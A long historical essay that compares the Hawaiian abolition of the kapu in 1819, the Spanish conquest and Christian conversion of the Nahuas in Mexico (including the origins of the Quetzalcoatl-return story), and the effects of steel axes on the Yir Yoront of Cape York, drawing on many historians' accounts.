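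The role of disease in the abolition is harder to judge. An epidemic early in the century killed commoners and several of Kamehameha's chief advisers, including Ka'ahumanu's father. The Punahou Bulletin suggests that the failure of chiefs and priests to stop such deaths cast doubt on their sacred authority. It may have, but people can also take an epidemic as a sign that the gods are real and angry, as some Hawaiians did when they linked new sicknesses to Cook's anger. Neither Ka'ahumanu's speech nor Kamakau's list of the steps to abolition mentions disease. The scale of the disease is also uncertain, because modern estimates of the population when Cook arrived range from under 100,000 to at least 800,000, according to the notes to the National Park Service history.

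Tahiti's example seems to deserve more weight than either. Victoria University of Wellington's *New view of Polynesian conversion to Christianity* reports that in 1815 Pomare II, a Tahitian chief back from exile after a civil war, ordered his people to destroy their temples, and that he had 67 churches built. Argonauts of the Eastern Atlantic's *Specimens of the principal kinds of native cloth* notes that Liholiho and Ka'ahumanu knew about this. Webb's objection does not apply here, because Tahitians were fellow Polynesians with a similar system of kapu. Hawaiian tradition even held that Pā'ao, a priest from Tahiti, had introduced war temples and human sacrifice, and Hewahewa was the last high priest of Pā'ao's line. News that Tahitians had burned their temples, and that their ruler had emerged stronger, would have meant more to him than how sailors ate. This is an inference, since no record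 survives of what Hewahewa thought.

The anthropologist Jeffrey Sissons has suggested that Liholiho's family ended the kapu as a first step towards a marriage with Tahiti's Christian ruling house, according to McCoy (2014) in *The Significance of Religious Ritual in Ancient Hawai‘i*. If so, the plan failed.

### Who stood to gain

The women at the centre of the story had their own reasons to want the kapu abolished. Robert Redfield pointed to a contradiction in their position, since they were descended from gods yet had to follow the same food rules as any fisherman's wife. But Webb was "loath" to believe that the "whim" of two powerful women could have caused so great a change, and added that chiefly women suffered less from the kapu than common women.

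Ka'ahumanu had a practical reason to want the kapu abolished. Rulers discussed serious business in temples, which she could not enter, so she could not have governed effectively under it. She had also been the object of a kapu herself. Her father had warned Kamehameha on his deathbed that only Ka'ahumanu, Kamehameha's own wife, could take the kingdom from him. Kamehameha responded by forbidding any other man to sleep with her, on pain of death, and in 1809 he executed his own nephew for doing so. *Captive Women in Paradise 1796-1826* (Arista, 2011) interprets that kapu as a political measure to stop an ambitious chief from allying himself with her. Most of the leading chiefs and commanders were her relatives or associates.

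The divided inheritance gave Ka'ahumanu a motive. Kekuaokalani had the war god and a claim to the priests' support, and everyone at Kailua knew that the last nephew in his position, Kamehameha, had overthrown the heir. William Davenport and Webb both argue that Ka'ahumanu forced the issue quickly, before an opposition could organise around Kekuaokalani. Once the war god had lost its official standing, owning it no longer gave anyone a claim on the kingdom. Land gave her another reason. A new king traditionally took back the chiefs' lands and redistributed them, and Kamehameha had given land outright to Ka'ahumanu's group of chiefs. In Stephenie Levin's account, these chiefs wanted power to pass by heredity alone, without a ritual that could go against them. Five years later, when Liholiho died, a council of chiefs made hereditary succession the law.

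I find this the most convincing of the explanations on timing, though Kamakau supplies an awkward detail.­

Her own brothers were among those who wanted the eating ban back, which is hard to explain if abolition served the family's interests. Keōpūolani's case is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because she gave up more sacred privilege than anyone and gained no office. Hewahewa lost his office. He may have lost his faith, or he may have seen Kekuaokalani, who was next in line for his post, as a rival. Davenport concluded that we will never know.

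### Guns and sandalwood

Davenport and Webb also built larger theories in which foreign goods play a large part. By 1819 the chiefs were deep in debt for imports. They paid in sandalwood, and commoners who were cutting it in the hills could not grow food or pay their usual taxes. Davenport argued that the government had to choose between its trade and its priests, who took a large share of the country's labour and produce. He also thought commoners could see by then that guns were at least as effective as gods. Webb argued that muskets and trade gave the leading chiefs a power that no longer depended on kinship or ritual, and that the kapu had become an obstacle to a state that was already forming.

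Levin questioned the argument about cost, doubting that anyone could show how heavy a burden the priests were, or that relief from it was worth giving up a whole religion. Rhodes and Greene report that the priests kept their lands afterwards and lived on them as gentry, so the saving must have come mostly from ending the rites. Scaletta objects more broadly to Webb's theory. If the growth of states required someone to end the kapu, then Ka'ahumanu had no real choice, and any outcome would have fitted the theory.

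Kamehameha's reign is a problem for both accounts. He had foreign guns, foreign advisers and the whole sandalwood trade, and he used his power to enforce the kapu. The same guns would have served an heir who wanted to restore it, but they also removed the old penalty for impiety. Kamakau said that a ruler who allowed free eating soon lost his lands, and in 1819 chiefs and priests did gather around a more pious rival, but they lost to better-armed troops. Sandalwood also helped the king, who could buy loyalty with it at the August council. Technology made it possible for a Hawaiian ruler to abolish the kapu and survive, but the decision to try came from a quarrel over the succession and from a few people at Kailua.

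Events elsewhere in Polynesia count against giving those few people all the credit. Within little more than ten years, Tahiti, Hawaii and fifteen related societies destroyed or desecrated all their temples, according to the Berghahn Books summary of Sissons's *The Polynesian Iconoclasm*. Unrelated local quarrels are unlikely to explain all seventeen cases. Some societies were copying their neighbours, and foreign ships were visiting all of them. If Ka'ahumanu had failed, somebody in Hawaii might well have tried again within a few years.

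### What people kept

The burning ended public worship and broke up the organised priesthood, but it had much less effect on private belief. John Young, an Englishman who had long served Kamehameha, told a visitor in 1822 that people had hidden their images more often than they had destroyed them, and that some still hoped for a counter-revolution. Around then, the king and queen of Kauai found more than a hundred images in mountain caves on the island of Hawaii and burned them. In 1825 a British party looted a temple near Kealakekua. The temple's old priest could not save the carved gods, but he refused to let the party take the feathered images that held the bones of kings.

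Most Hawaiians had taken little part in the worship of the great gods, which was largely the business of chiefs. They kept their family guardians, their healing rites and their worship of Pele, the goddess of the volcano. McCoy mentions wooden images from caves, carved with metal tools, so at least some Hawaiians used the foreigners' iron to keep making images of their own gods. Change came with the next generation. Frederick Bennett, who visited in 1834 and 1835, thought that young Hawaiians looked at a ruined temple much as the British looked at druid stones.

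### Chiefs, letters and a new kapu

The missionaries who arrived in 1820 had to ask permission to stay. The chiefs were doubtful, but Young spoke in the missionaries' favor, and Liholiho let them stay for a year on trial. Keōpūolani was the first to be won over. She spent her last five months, in 1823, at Lahaina with two American missionaries and a Tahitian Christian named Taua, and she asked for baptism, as Mookini recounts in *Keopuolani, Sacred Wife, Queen Mother, 1778-1823*.

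Ka'ahumanu took longer. Kamakau says that after years under her husband's edict she wanted some freedom, and that she enjoyed rum and affairs with other women's husbands. Her early teachers included Christians from Bora Bora, near Tahiti, some of whom lived in her household. In 1824 she and other chiefs began sending out teachers of the alphabet. The next year the boy king Kauikeaouli, who had succeeded his brother, announced that his was "a nation of reading and writing". Ka'ahumanu toured the islands and taught old women the Lord's Prayer one at a time. Husbands built small prayer houses for their wives, in a country where only men had had household shrines. But Ka'ahumanu, who had fought to let women eat pork, also told her people that women were "an altar to sin". The missionaries' own magazine reported in 1826 that multitudes still worshipped the old gods in secret, although Kamakau,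 who wrote as a Christian, claims that paganism died out at this time.

In 1825 a chiefess on Maui sold one of her attendants, Leoiki, to the captain of a British whaler for the length of a voyage. The council of chiefs responded with a kapu that forbade women to go out to ships for prostitution. Visiting sailors assumed that the missionaries now made the laws. Crews rioted, and one ship fired its cannon at a missionary's house. John Percival, who commanded an American warship, threatened to shoot the missionary Hiram Bingham. The chiefs lifted the kapu until Percival left in May 1826, then restored it. A month later they exiled a woman to the barren island of Kaho'olawe for openly defying it.

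Arista argues that the sailors were wrong to blame the missionaries for the ban. The missionaries wanted it, but the chiefs declared the kapu and punished people who broke it, which the missionaries had no power to do. She compares it with the kapu that Kamehameha had once placed on Ka'ahumanu, who was now enforcing one herself. Herman gives the missionaries a larger role. They controlled the only printing press, and in December 1825 they issued the Ten Commandments together with a tract in which the highest chiefs urged people to obey them. Arista has the better case for the 1820s, since the chiefs could suspend and restore the ban as they pleased. Herman's argument is stronger for the following decades, because Westerners increasingly wrote and administered the law.

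In 1827 the chiefs published the spoken ban as a law with a fine, and in 1840 the kingdom adopted its first constitution. Hawaiians kept using the old word *kapu* after both changes. They called Sunday *lā kapu*, the forbidden day, and the penal code of 1850 declared that "the Lord's day is taboo" and set a fine for dancing on it.

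## Mexico after 1519: Cortés, Quetzalcoatl and Christian conversion

Hawaii's chiefs ended their state religion themselves and later chose its replacement, but in Mexico foreigners made both decisions after winning a war. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about five hundred men. On 8 November the ruler Moctezuma let him into Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps a quarter of a million people. The inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in mid-1520, but Cortés returned with a larger force and many thousands of Indigenous allies, and the city fell in August 1521.

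The people of Tenochtitlan called themselves the Mexica. They dominated an empire of rival city-states. Most people in the empire spoke Nahuatl, and historians call them Nahuas. "Aztec" is a later outsiders' word for the empire and its rulers. The familiar story that Moctezuma gave this empire away because he mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl took about half a century to develop, and its earliest version doesn't include a god. In the familiar version, Quetzalcoatl had left for the east and promised to return in the very year that Cortés landed.

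### When the god enters

Cortés gave his account in the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, after he had lost Tenochtitlan and before he retook it. Fitch (2004) reprints the main passage in *Cortes on Meeting Moctezuma*. In it, Moctezuma tells Cortés that his people descend from immigrants. The lord who led them there went home, and when he came back they had married local women and would not follow him. They had always heard that his descendants would come to conquer them. Moctezuma names no god in the speech, and he submits to the emperor Charles, treating Cortés only as Charles's agent. Then he opens his robes, pinches his own arms and says that he is flesh and bone like the Spaniards, whatever his enemies have told them about his being a god.

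Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) explains why Cortés needed such a speech. He had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission, and Charles could lawfully annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he took in a just war. If Moctezuma had sworn loyalty in 1519, the uprising of 1520 was treason. Cortés wrote that a notary had recorded the submission but that the papers were lost. The friar Bartolomé de Las Casas did not believe him, and asked how Moctezuma could have understood Spanish well enough to give up his kingdom. He also recalled someone asking Cortés whether Moctezuma had sent messengers with gifts, begging him to leave. Cortés roared with laughter and said that Moctezuma had done so more than thirty times.

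Las Casas hated the conquest and may have embellished the anecdote, but Cortés himself reported one such offer, in a passage that Fitch (2004) reprints in *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards*. Six lords promised a yearly tribute of gold, silver, precious stones, slaves and cotton cloth if Cortés stayed away from Moctezuma's lands, which they said were very barren.

Townsend thinks Cortés based his story of the surrender on something Moctezuma really said. The speech has the style of courtly Nahuatl, and it mentions the Mexica's history of migration, which the Spaniards could hardly have known about otherwise. A host can tell guests that they are in their own house out of politeness, without meaning to give it to them. Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) mainly disputes the supposed surrender. In Restall's account, Moctezuma was drawing some curious strangers into his power,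 much as he collected animals for his palace zoo. Restall calls the Spanish version "mythistory", which The New York Review of Books explains as a story that starts from the historical record but that its tellers shape with their own beliefs, for political gain.

Quetzalcoatl, or "feathered serpent", was a real Nahua god. But Susan Gillespie, whose study of the sixteenth-century texts Townsend relies on, found no pre-conquest story of his return. In Spanish texts of the 1530s, two would-be kings quarrel and one leads his followers away. The one who leaves is a mortal, and his name varies. Some Spanish-language writers began calling him Quetzalcoatl only in the 1540s. One of them was Motolinía, a Franciscan friar who had arrived in 1524. He wrote that people took the white sails for the god's temples coming over the sea, and that when the Spaniards landed, people decided the newcomers were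 many gods.

The first printed version appeared in 1552, in López de Gómara's *Historia de la conquista de México*. Gómara had been Cortés's chaplain in Spain and never went to America. The book's modern editor, Jorge Gurría Lacroix, shows that Gómara copied from Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's captains, and also used Motolinía. In Gómara's account, people on the shore say the ships are Quetzalcoatl arriving with his temples on his back. This is so close to Motolinía's line that it hardly counts as independent evidence. In another chapter, a devil tells Moctezuma that Quetzalcoatl is angry at receiving too few sacrifices and has sided with the strangers. There the god is Cortés's ally, so Gómara had not settled on the idea that they were the same person.

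The full story is in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life that the Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants. According to World History Commons' *The Florentine Codex*, Sahagún gathered the accounts behind Book 12 from elders around 1553–55, more than thirty years after the events. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 03*, Moctezuma "thought and believed that it was Topiltzin Quetzalcoatl who had landed", though another translation has only "it was as if he thought". He sends five envoys with gifts, including the god's costume. When they meet, in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*, Moctezuma welcomes Cortés to a "seat of authority" that he has been keeping for him. This welcome resembles the speech in Cortés's 1520 letter and may be an independent memory of it. But the letter had been in print since 1522, and Sahagún's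 assistants had studied with friars who could have read it.

Book 12 also describes Moctezuma's officials identifying an earlier captain, Juan de Grijalva, as Quetzalcoatl in 1518. That makes it less significant that Cortés arrived in 1519, which was One Reed, Quetzalcoatl's year in the Nahua calendar.

### Why Nahuas might have repeated it

Sahagún's assistants were the sons and grandsons of the nobles and priests whom other Nahuas blamed for failing to stop the Spaniards. Diego Durán, a friar who grew up speaking Nahuatl, recorded a speech in which Moctezuma calls his seers frauds who pretend to know the future. Townsend suggests that the young men defended their families by insisting that their elders had read the signs correctly, and that the truth had paralysed them. Book 12 opens with a list of omens, which Felipe Fernández-Armesto found closely match those in Greek and Latin books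 at the assistants' school. Most of the assistants came from Tlatelolco, a neighbouring city that Tenochtitlan had conquered, so they may also have enjoyed describing a Mexica ruler in a panic.

Their reasons for telling the story don't make it false. A stronger objection is that the elders could not have known what Moctezuma thought, because his closest advisers died in the war. James Lockhart noticed that the book reads like a fable until the fighting in the capital starts, and then like a military record. Men who were young warriors in 1520 would have seen the battles but not the council meetings.

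Townsend's claim that Quetzalcoatl was not a very prominent god in Tenochtitlan is less convincing. Carrasco, criticising a later book of hers, points out that a round temple to Quetzalcoatl faced the Templo Mayor, the great pyramid at the centre of the city. Moctezuma certainly knew who Quetzalcoatl was, but that doesn't show he expected the god to arrive by sea.

### What *teotl* meant

Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, which the Spaniards turned into *teules*. Sixteenth-century dictionaries translate *teotl* as "god", but *La naturaleza de los españoles* (Pastrana Flores 2009) shows how much else the word covered. Nahuas called the sun *teotl* for its beauty and the sea *teotl* for its size and ferocity. They also put the word before the names of the dead. In compounds it could mean "large" or "genuine", and *teupiltontli* meant a very naughty boy. Sahagún concluded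 that *teotl* meant something extreme, whether good or evil.

Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who fought under Cortés, translated *teules* as "gods or demons", and one of his stories makes little sense if the word meant only "god". When some coastal allies asked for help against the Mexica, Cortés sent them an old musketeer called Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and told him to fire shots in the air as he went. The local chiefs announced that they were bringing a *teul* to kill their enemies. They seem to have meant a dangerous sorcerer whom they could use against others.

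The use of *teotl* in Book 12 fits this reading. After the surrender, the defeated nobles call Cortés *tecuhtli*, "lord", as subjects would. One furious priest, who refuses to hand over gold, calls him *teotl*, but Cuauhtemoc, the last Mexica ruler, calms the priest and goes back to *tecuhtli*. Townsend infers that *teotl* was a name for powerful strangers who had no place in the Nahua political order, and that other titles fitted them better once they ruled it.

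Pastrana Flores also found that only eleven of 25 histories in the native tradition call the Spaniards gods, and five of those eleven draw on just two sources. Nahuas had fairly definite ideas about what a god in human form could do. In the 1530s, Andrés Mixcoatl persuaded villagers in the mountains of Puebla that he was a god. They believed that he commanded the rain and hail, and one witness said that he ate only copal, the incense burned for the gods. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan, by contrast, ate so much that Nahuas were still complaining about it a generation later.

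### The best case for early belief

León-Portilla, in *Quetzalcóatl-Cortés en la conquista de México* (1974), argues that some Nahuas at first took the strangers for gods, though he grants that Cortés probably invented the speeches of surrender. His most important evidence comes from annals from Tlatelolco, in which Moctezuma's envoy offers sacrifices in front of Cortés and holds out blood to him in an "eagle vessel". Cortés is disgusted and strikes the man with his sword. León-Portilla dated these annals to 1528, which would make them the earliest Nahua account by far. Lockhart put them in the 1540s, because in 1528 Nahuas had not yet learned to write their language in the Latin alphabet. Even so, the annals are older than Book 12 and agree with it about the blood, although they do not mention Quetzalcoatl.

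The most telling scene may be one from Tapia, the captain whose account Gómara copied. Some Tlaxcalans, whose state was then fighting the Spaniards, came to the camp with several kinds of offerings. They told Cortés that if he was a god who ate flesh and blood, he should eat the people they had brought. If he was a kind god, there were incense and feathers, and if he was a man, there were turkeys, bread and cherries. If they had already decided what he was, they would have brought only one of these. Moctezuma apparently tested the Spaniards too. In Book 12 he sends magicians to make them ill, which suggests he was not sure they were gods. The magicians' failure seemed to count in the Spaniards' favour.

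Some Nahuas probably wondered whether the newcomers were more than human, as some Hawaiians did about Cook, and they tried to find out. They may not have wondered for long. The Spanish chronicler Francisco Cervantes de Salazar wrote that Moctezuma gave up the idea before Cortés reached the capital, after looking for a long while at the heads of two dead Spaniards.

A very similar story comes from Peru, where people called the Spaniards *viracochas*, after the creator god Viracocha, who in some versions of the myth had walked away across the sea. Pedro Cieza de León, who wrote about twenty years after Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, was told that supporters of Atahualpa's rival Huascar first used the name, because they had prayed for help and strangers had then arrived and captured their enemy. By his account, the name was praise for a useful ally. Any belief behind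 it later faded, and *wiracocha* became an ordinary Quechua word for a gentleman or a white man.

### How the Spaniards won

Moctezuma acted like an experienced ruler. He had the coast watched, sent painters to record the number of men, horses and ships, and received constant reports as the Spaniards came inland. Townsend argues that he let them into the city because he could not risk a battle. The Spaniards won in open country, and subject cities tolerated Mexica rule partly because the Mexica seemed unbeatable. Even if he had won, heavy losses outside his capital could have ended his rule.

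Griffiths blames the defeat on disease and local rivalries. Restall, according to ICT, also names Spanish steel. Townsend gives technology more weight than most recent historians do, although she rejects the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for white gods. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and a few horsemen could break up a crowd of warriors. Even so, the Mexica killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand of their Tlaxcalan allies on the night the Spaniards fled the city. Seven ships brought replacements in mid-1520, and three more arrived early in 1521. By late April Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and eighteen cannon.

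Those numbers would still have been far too small without Indigenous armies, and Townsend's best argument is that Spanish supplies helped keep these allies. The Tlaxcalans were old enemies of the Mexica, but they fought the Spaniards first and made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages. When the Mexica later captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many allies went home. The usual explanation for their return is that Mexica priests had promised a victory within eight days and it did not come. In Cortés's account, they returned just after another ship had landed powder and crossbows. Cortés had good reason to think people followed him for his supplies, so the timing he gives is not proof, and hatred of the Mexica was clearly a major reason people joined him. But the two explanations are compatible, because Spanish supplies gave people who hated the Mexica a chance of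 winning.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. Townsend doubts that it decided the war, because it killed Cortés's allies as well as the Mexica. But when it killed the lords of some allied towns, the people asked Cortés to choose the successors.

The Mexica understood the technological gap well. The word for iron or metal, *tepoztli*, recurs throughout Book 12. They made extra-long spears to use against horses and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon but had no powder for it, they sank it in the lake. The Spaniards built a catapult that didn't work, though Cortés believed it had terrified everyone. In the Nahua account, the stone went almost straight up and landed behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards stood around jabbing their fingers in each other's faces.

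### Five years of indifference

The Nahuas did not become Christians just because they had been defeated. Motolinía, one of twelve Franciscans who arrived in 1524, admitted that people ignored them for the first five years. In 1526 the friars staged a Christian wedding for a prince and urged other nobles to give up having several wives. The nobles replied that Spaniards had more than one woman too. When Cortés ordered noble families to send their sons to the friars' school, many sent servants' children instead, confident that the friars would not notice. In a later text, based on notes of a debate in 1524, Nahua priests say that losing their power and kingdom is enough, and that they would die before giving up their gods.

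These people had just seen what Spanish steel, horses and ships could do. If admiration for superior technology were enough to change a people's religion, it should have changed theirs.

Force worked better. In January 1525 the friars and their pupils began driving the priests out of the temples at Texcoco and burning the buildings, and they did the same in other cities. Conquerors in central Mexico had always burned a defeated town's temple and carried off its gods, so people understood the fires as a sign of defeat. The old state cult also lost the government that had paid for it, and its public sacrifices ended. The church punished some who resisted. In 1539 the first bishop of Mexico had don Carlos, a nobleman of Texcoco, burned at the stake for urging others to keep to their ancestors' ways.

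The friars concentrated on boys. Those who entered the schools lived apart from their families, learned doctrine by heart and went out to smash religious images and inform on their elders. At Tlaxcala in 1527 a nobleman killed his own son, Cristóbal, who had been destroying the household's images and pouring away its pulque, an alcoholic drink. The teaching could be very poor. Motolinía remembered an old friar who taught singing in rapid Spanish to boys who understood none of it, though they soon learned the songs. By 1536 the Franciscans had opened a college for noblemen's sons at Tlatelolco, where the best students learned Latin. Several of them later helped to write the Florentine Codex. The schools gave the friars influence over the next generation of rulers, and commoners were used to following their rulers in matters of worship.

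Baptism spread much faster than religious instruction. The Franciscan Pedro de Gante claimed in 1529 that he and a companion had baptised more than 200,000 people, sometimes 14,000 in a day. Even if the real figures were several times smaller, few of those people can have known much about the religion they were joining. Many probably accepted baptism as a sensible precaution and a way to acknowledge their new rulers.

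Epidemics continued throughout the century, with terrible ones in 1545–48 and 1576–81, and by 1600 the Indigenous population was probably a small fraction of its former size. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* states that many people took smallpox as a sign that God favoured the Spaniards. Some may have, but it also killed the Tlaxcalans, who fought for the Spaniards. The loss of elders probably mattered more to conversion, because their successors had grown up with the friars.

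### Was it a "spiritual conquest"?

The French historian Robert Ricard gave the conversion its best-known name in *The Spiritual Conquest of Mexico* (1933). He described how Franciscans, Dominicans and Augustinians founded a church between about 1523 and 1572. Ricard thought they had largely succeeded, though they had failed to train Indigenous priests. He worked mostly from the friars' own writings, which are a very good source on what the friars taught but a much weaker one on what the Nahuas understood, so his book made the Nahuas look rather passive.

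Lockhart and other historians turned to documents that Nahuas wrote for themselves in Nahuatl, such as wills, land records and town council minutes. They survive in quantity from about 1550, and they show communities going about their own business in largely familiar ways. Lockhart thought it very unlikely that such people had just spent "twenty-five undocumented years in wide-mouthed amazement". In *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) he divided the changes into three stages, which he first noticed in the language:

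- From 1519 to about 1545–50, Nahuatl hardly changed. Speakers described new things with old words, and called a horse a "deer".
- From about 1545–50 to 1640–50, they borrowed many Spanish nouns but little else. Nahua nobles ran Spanish-style town councils, and towns built large churches.
- From about 1640–50 to 1800, they also borrowed verbs, small connecting words and sounds, as many more people became bilingual and dealt with Spaniards individually.

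The stages of language change follow the amount of daily contact between ordinary Nahuas and Spaniards. The conquest was the greatest shock, but it came in the stage when the language changed least. Words are an imperfect guide to values, since someone can stop believing in a god without borrowing a Spanish verb. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that Nahuas were overwhelmed by a superior civilization and copied it wholesale.

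Lockhart also tried to explain why the second stage went so smoothly. Each city-state, or *altepetl*, had always had its own god and temple, and took pride in both. Now it had a patron saint and a church, and it competed with its neighbours over those. Lockhart called this "double mistaken identity", because the friars saw a Christian parish, the Nahuas saw an altepetl, and each side assumed that the other's institution was one it already knew.

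Louise Burkhart's *The Slippery Earth* (1989) finds the same thing in sermons. The friars preached a struggle between good and evil, but the Nahuas thought in terms of order and chaos. Nahuatl had no word for "sin", so the friars used a word for damage that also applied to broken objects. For "devil" they chose *tlacatecolotl*, "human owl", a shape-changing sorcerer, which left *teotl* free to mean the Christian God. This is one reason why the later dictionaries are poor evidence for what people had called the Spaniards in 1519. These word choices also meant that a Nahua could accept every word of a sermon but understand it differently from the preacher.

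The ambiguity also makes surviving pre-Christian beliefs hard to identify. Sahagún complained in 1576 that pilgrims to the shrine of the Virgin of Guadalupe called her Tonantzin, the name of a goddess once worshipped on the same hill. But *tonantzin* only means "our mother", and friars also used it for Mary, so the name does not show whom the pilgrims had in mind.

### What changed and what lasted

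By the later sixteenth century, public human sacrifice and the priesthood that performed it were gone, and nobles could no longer openly have several wives. Nahuas paid for churches, left money for masses in their wills and by most signs considered themselves Christians. The Spanish had begun this change by force, but people who grew up as Christians did not need to be forced, and within three generations many Nahuas would have found their great-grandparents' religion shocking.

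The altepetl lasted much longer as the community people cared about most, and the difference between their own town and the next often still mattered more to them than the difference between "Spaniards" and "Indians". Farmers and healers also kept rites that the church condemned, often adding saints' names. Nahuas took up alphabetic writing, a Spanish technology, and used it for more than two centuries to defend their land in Nahuatl.

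Durán once scolded a Nahua man who had worked hard for his money and then spent it all on a wedding feast for his whole town. The man told him not to be surprised, because "we are still *nepantla*", in the middle. When Durán asked what they were in the middle of, the man said his people were not yet firmly rooted in the faith, so they followed neither one law nor the other, or else believed in God and also kept their old customs.

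## Steel axes in Aboriginal Australia and lowland Bolivia

Steel reached Mexico with soldiers, friars and smallpox, so its effects are very hard to separate from theirs. On the west coast of Cape York Peninsula, in the far north of Australia, steel axes arrived with far fewer other changes. In the 1930s most of the Yir Yoront, who lived near the mouth of the Coleman River, still hunted, fished and gathered their own food. A government reserve kept settlers off their land. The nearest mission, three days' walk to the south, gave away steel axes but kept out guns, liquor and the worst diseases.

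The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked in the area from 1933 to 1935 and spent thirteen months in the bush with the Yir Yoront without seeing another white man. His essay *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians*, a chapter of *Human Problems in Technological Change* (1952), became a classic. He argued that the axes were undermining Yir Yoront beliefs and that the whole culture would probably collapse. Sixteen years later, another anthropologist went to see whether it had collapsed.

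### A tool that women used and men owned

The Yir Yoront already had stone axes, although their flat country has no suitable stone. The axe heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a chain of male trading partners. Spears tipped with stingray spines went the other way. A Yir Yoront man gave about a dozen spears for one axe head, but 150 miles further south a single spear bought one. Partners usually met in the dry season at the great initiation ceremonies, and trade was one reason people came.

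Only men made axes, but women used them more, mostly to cut firewood. A woman had to borrow an axe from her husband, or from her older brother or father if she had no husband, and return it promptly in good condition. A boy asked his father or older brother, but never his mother's brother, who might one day be his father-in-law. A man could say "my axe", while a woman said "your axe" or "his axe".

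Sharp thought that no two Yir Yoront ever dealt with each other as exact equals, and that constantly borrowing axes to cut firewood reminded everyone that men ranked above women and the old above the young. Men also owned the spears, but nobody else had to borrow them.

The stone axe also had a place in religion. The Yir Yoront had about two dozen clans, each with its own totems, the animals, objects and even activities that myth connected with the clan's ancestors. The axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and only men of that clan could display it or mime its use in ceremonies. People believed that the present repeated the world of the ancestors, and this belief could keep them from adopting useful inventions. The Yir Yoront crossed crocodile-infested rivers by clinging to a log. They knew that people forty-five miles to the north had bark canoes, and that the materials grew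 in Yir Yoront country. But they told Sharp that their own ancestors had not had canoes, and they assumed that the northerners' ancestors had.

### Axes for everyone

The first steel axes probably came along the old trade routes, before the Yir Yoront had regular contact with white people. Those axes presumably went to men, as stone ones did. The Anglicans who opened a mission near the mouth of the Mitchell River in 1915 did not restrict axes to men. They sold them in their store, paid for odd jobs with them and handed them out at Christmas parties to anyone who came, including women and children.

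A woman who got an axe from the mission called it "my" axe. Some old men had only a stone axe and had to ask their wives or sons to lend them a steel one. Trading partners mattered less now that axes also came from elsewhere, and the big ceremonies became less exciting with less trade. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers for axes and other goods.

Sharp warned that the steel axe was one of many changes and that nobody could isolate its results. Still, his evidence suggests that the upset in rank came mainly from the number of axes and who received them, rather than from the axe's advantages as a tool. It lasted longer than the stone axe and did some jobs better, but people used it for much the same things, and Sharp saw no improvement in their standard of living. He wrote that they spent whatever time they saved asleep. The Siane of the New Guinea Highlands, by contrast, later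 put much of the time they saved into ceremonies and politics.

The old men lost out partly because cattlemen had ridden into Yir Yoront country around 1900, before the mission opened, and shot or kidnapped people. Older men who knew that white people could be harsh stayed away from the missionaries and so missed the handouts of axes. But the handouts could have this effect only because steel was plentiful. Men could control stone axes because the stone came from so far away, and no missionary could have given children boxes of stone axe heads.

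### The predicted collapse

Sharp thought that the harm to people's beliefs went deeper than the harm to rank, and wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system." By the mid-1930s the Yir Yoront were trying to fit European goods into the totemic system by assigning them to the Corpse clan. They chose this clan because its totems included ghosts, which were white, and because they associated white men with death. But axes already belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. No myth explained where steel axes came from, and Sharp found nobody who had made up such a myth.

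Sharp had worked out the theory behind this in his 1937 doctoral thesis, which Taylor (1984) quotes at length in *Of Acts and Axes*. In it, myth, society and the physical world formed one interlocking system that could absorb small novelties but was "dangerously brittle", and a few large ones would bring it all down. Sharp had seen Aboriginal people around the cattle stations to the south who seemed to him to have lost all interest in life, and he expected much the same for the Yir Yoront. He thought a missionary who understood what was happening might then help them build a new religion.

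Some readers mistook the forecast for an account of what had happened. For example, the anthropologist Alfred Métraux retold the study in *The Revolution of the Ax* and wrote that the totemic system had already fallen into decay.

Sharp's own notes give a reason for doubt. One man of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan was left-handed, had a broken wrist and had three wives, one of them blind. He believed this was because his ancestor had had the same wrist and the same wives. People were clearly adjusting the myths to fit the facts. Sharp saw this too, but assumed they could not continue doing so when so many new things were arriving at once.

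### Edward River after 1968

John Taylor, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, had read Sharp's essay as an undergraduate and wanted to know what had become of the Yir Yoront. In 1968 he went to Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglicans had founded in 1938. He did fieldwork there in several periods until 1975 and returned in 1988.

Attendance at church services had fallen dramatically by the time Taylor arrived in 1968, the year after the state government took over the settlement. The church's earlier records, however, had suggested that Sharp was right and that a new religion had replaced the old one. In 1962 the superintendent had counted 4,824 communions since the first clergyman arrived, and by 1967 the missionaries had baptised some 270 people.

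Knowledge of the totems had survived much better. Taylor, in *Goods and Gods*, reports that adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation, and that he could match sacred places on his maps with places on Sharp's. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. The men may have lost control of the axes for a time and then recovered it, or the groups at Edward River may never have gone through that change. Either way, the reversal of rank that Sharp thought revolutionary was not visible there a generation later.

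People had also created the kind of myth that Sharp had looked for but not found. In one that Taylor recorded in 1969, God was teaching the Old People to read and write somewhere far to the east. They found it too hard, so they gave back the pencils, books and guns. God told them to keep their spears and sent them home with tobacco, sugar and bread.

Another myth told of two brothers who set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first, unburnt, were white. Those who were slightly burnt were Chinese or of mixed descent, and the badly charred became the ancestors of other Aboriginal people and of Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thinks this account of the origin of human races, about four sentences long, was added later, because the story makes sense without it.

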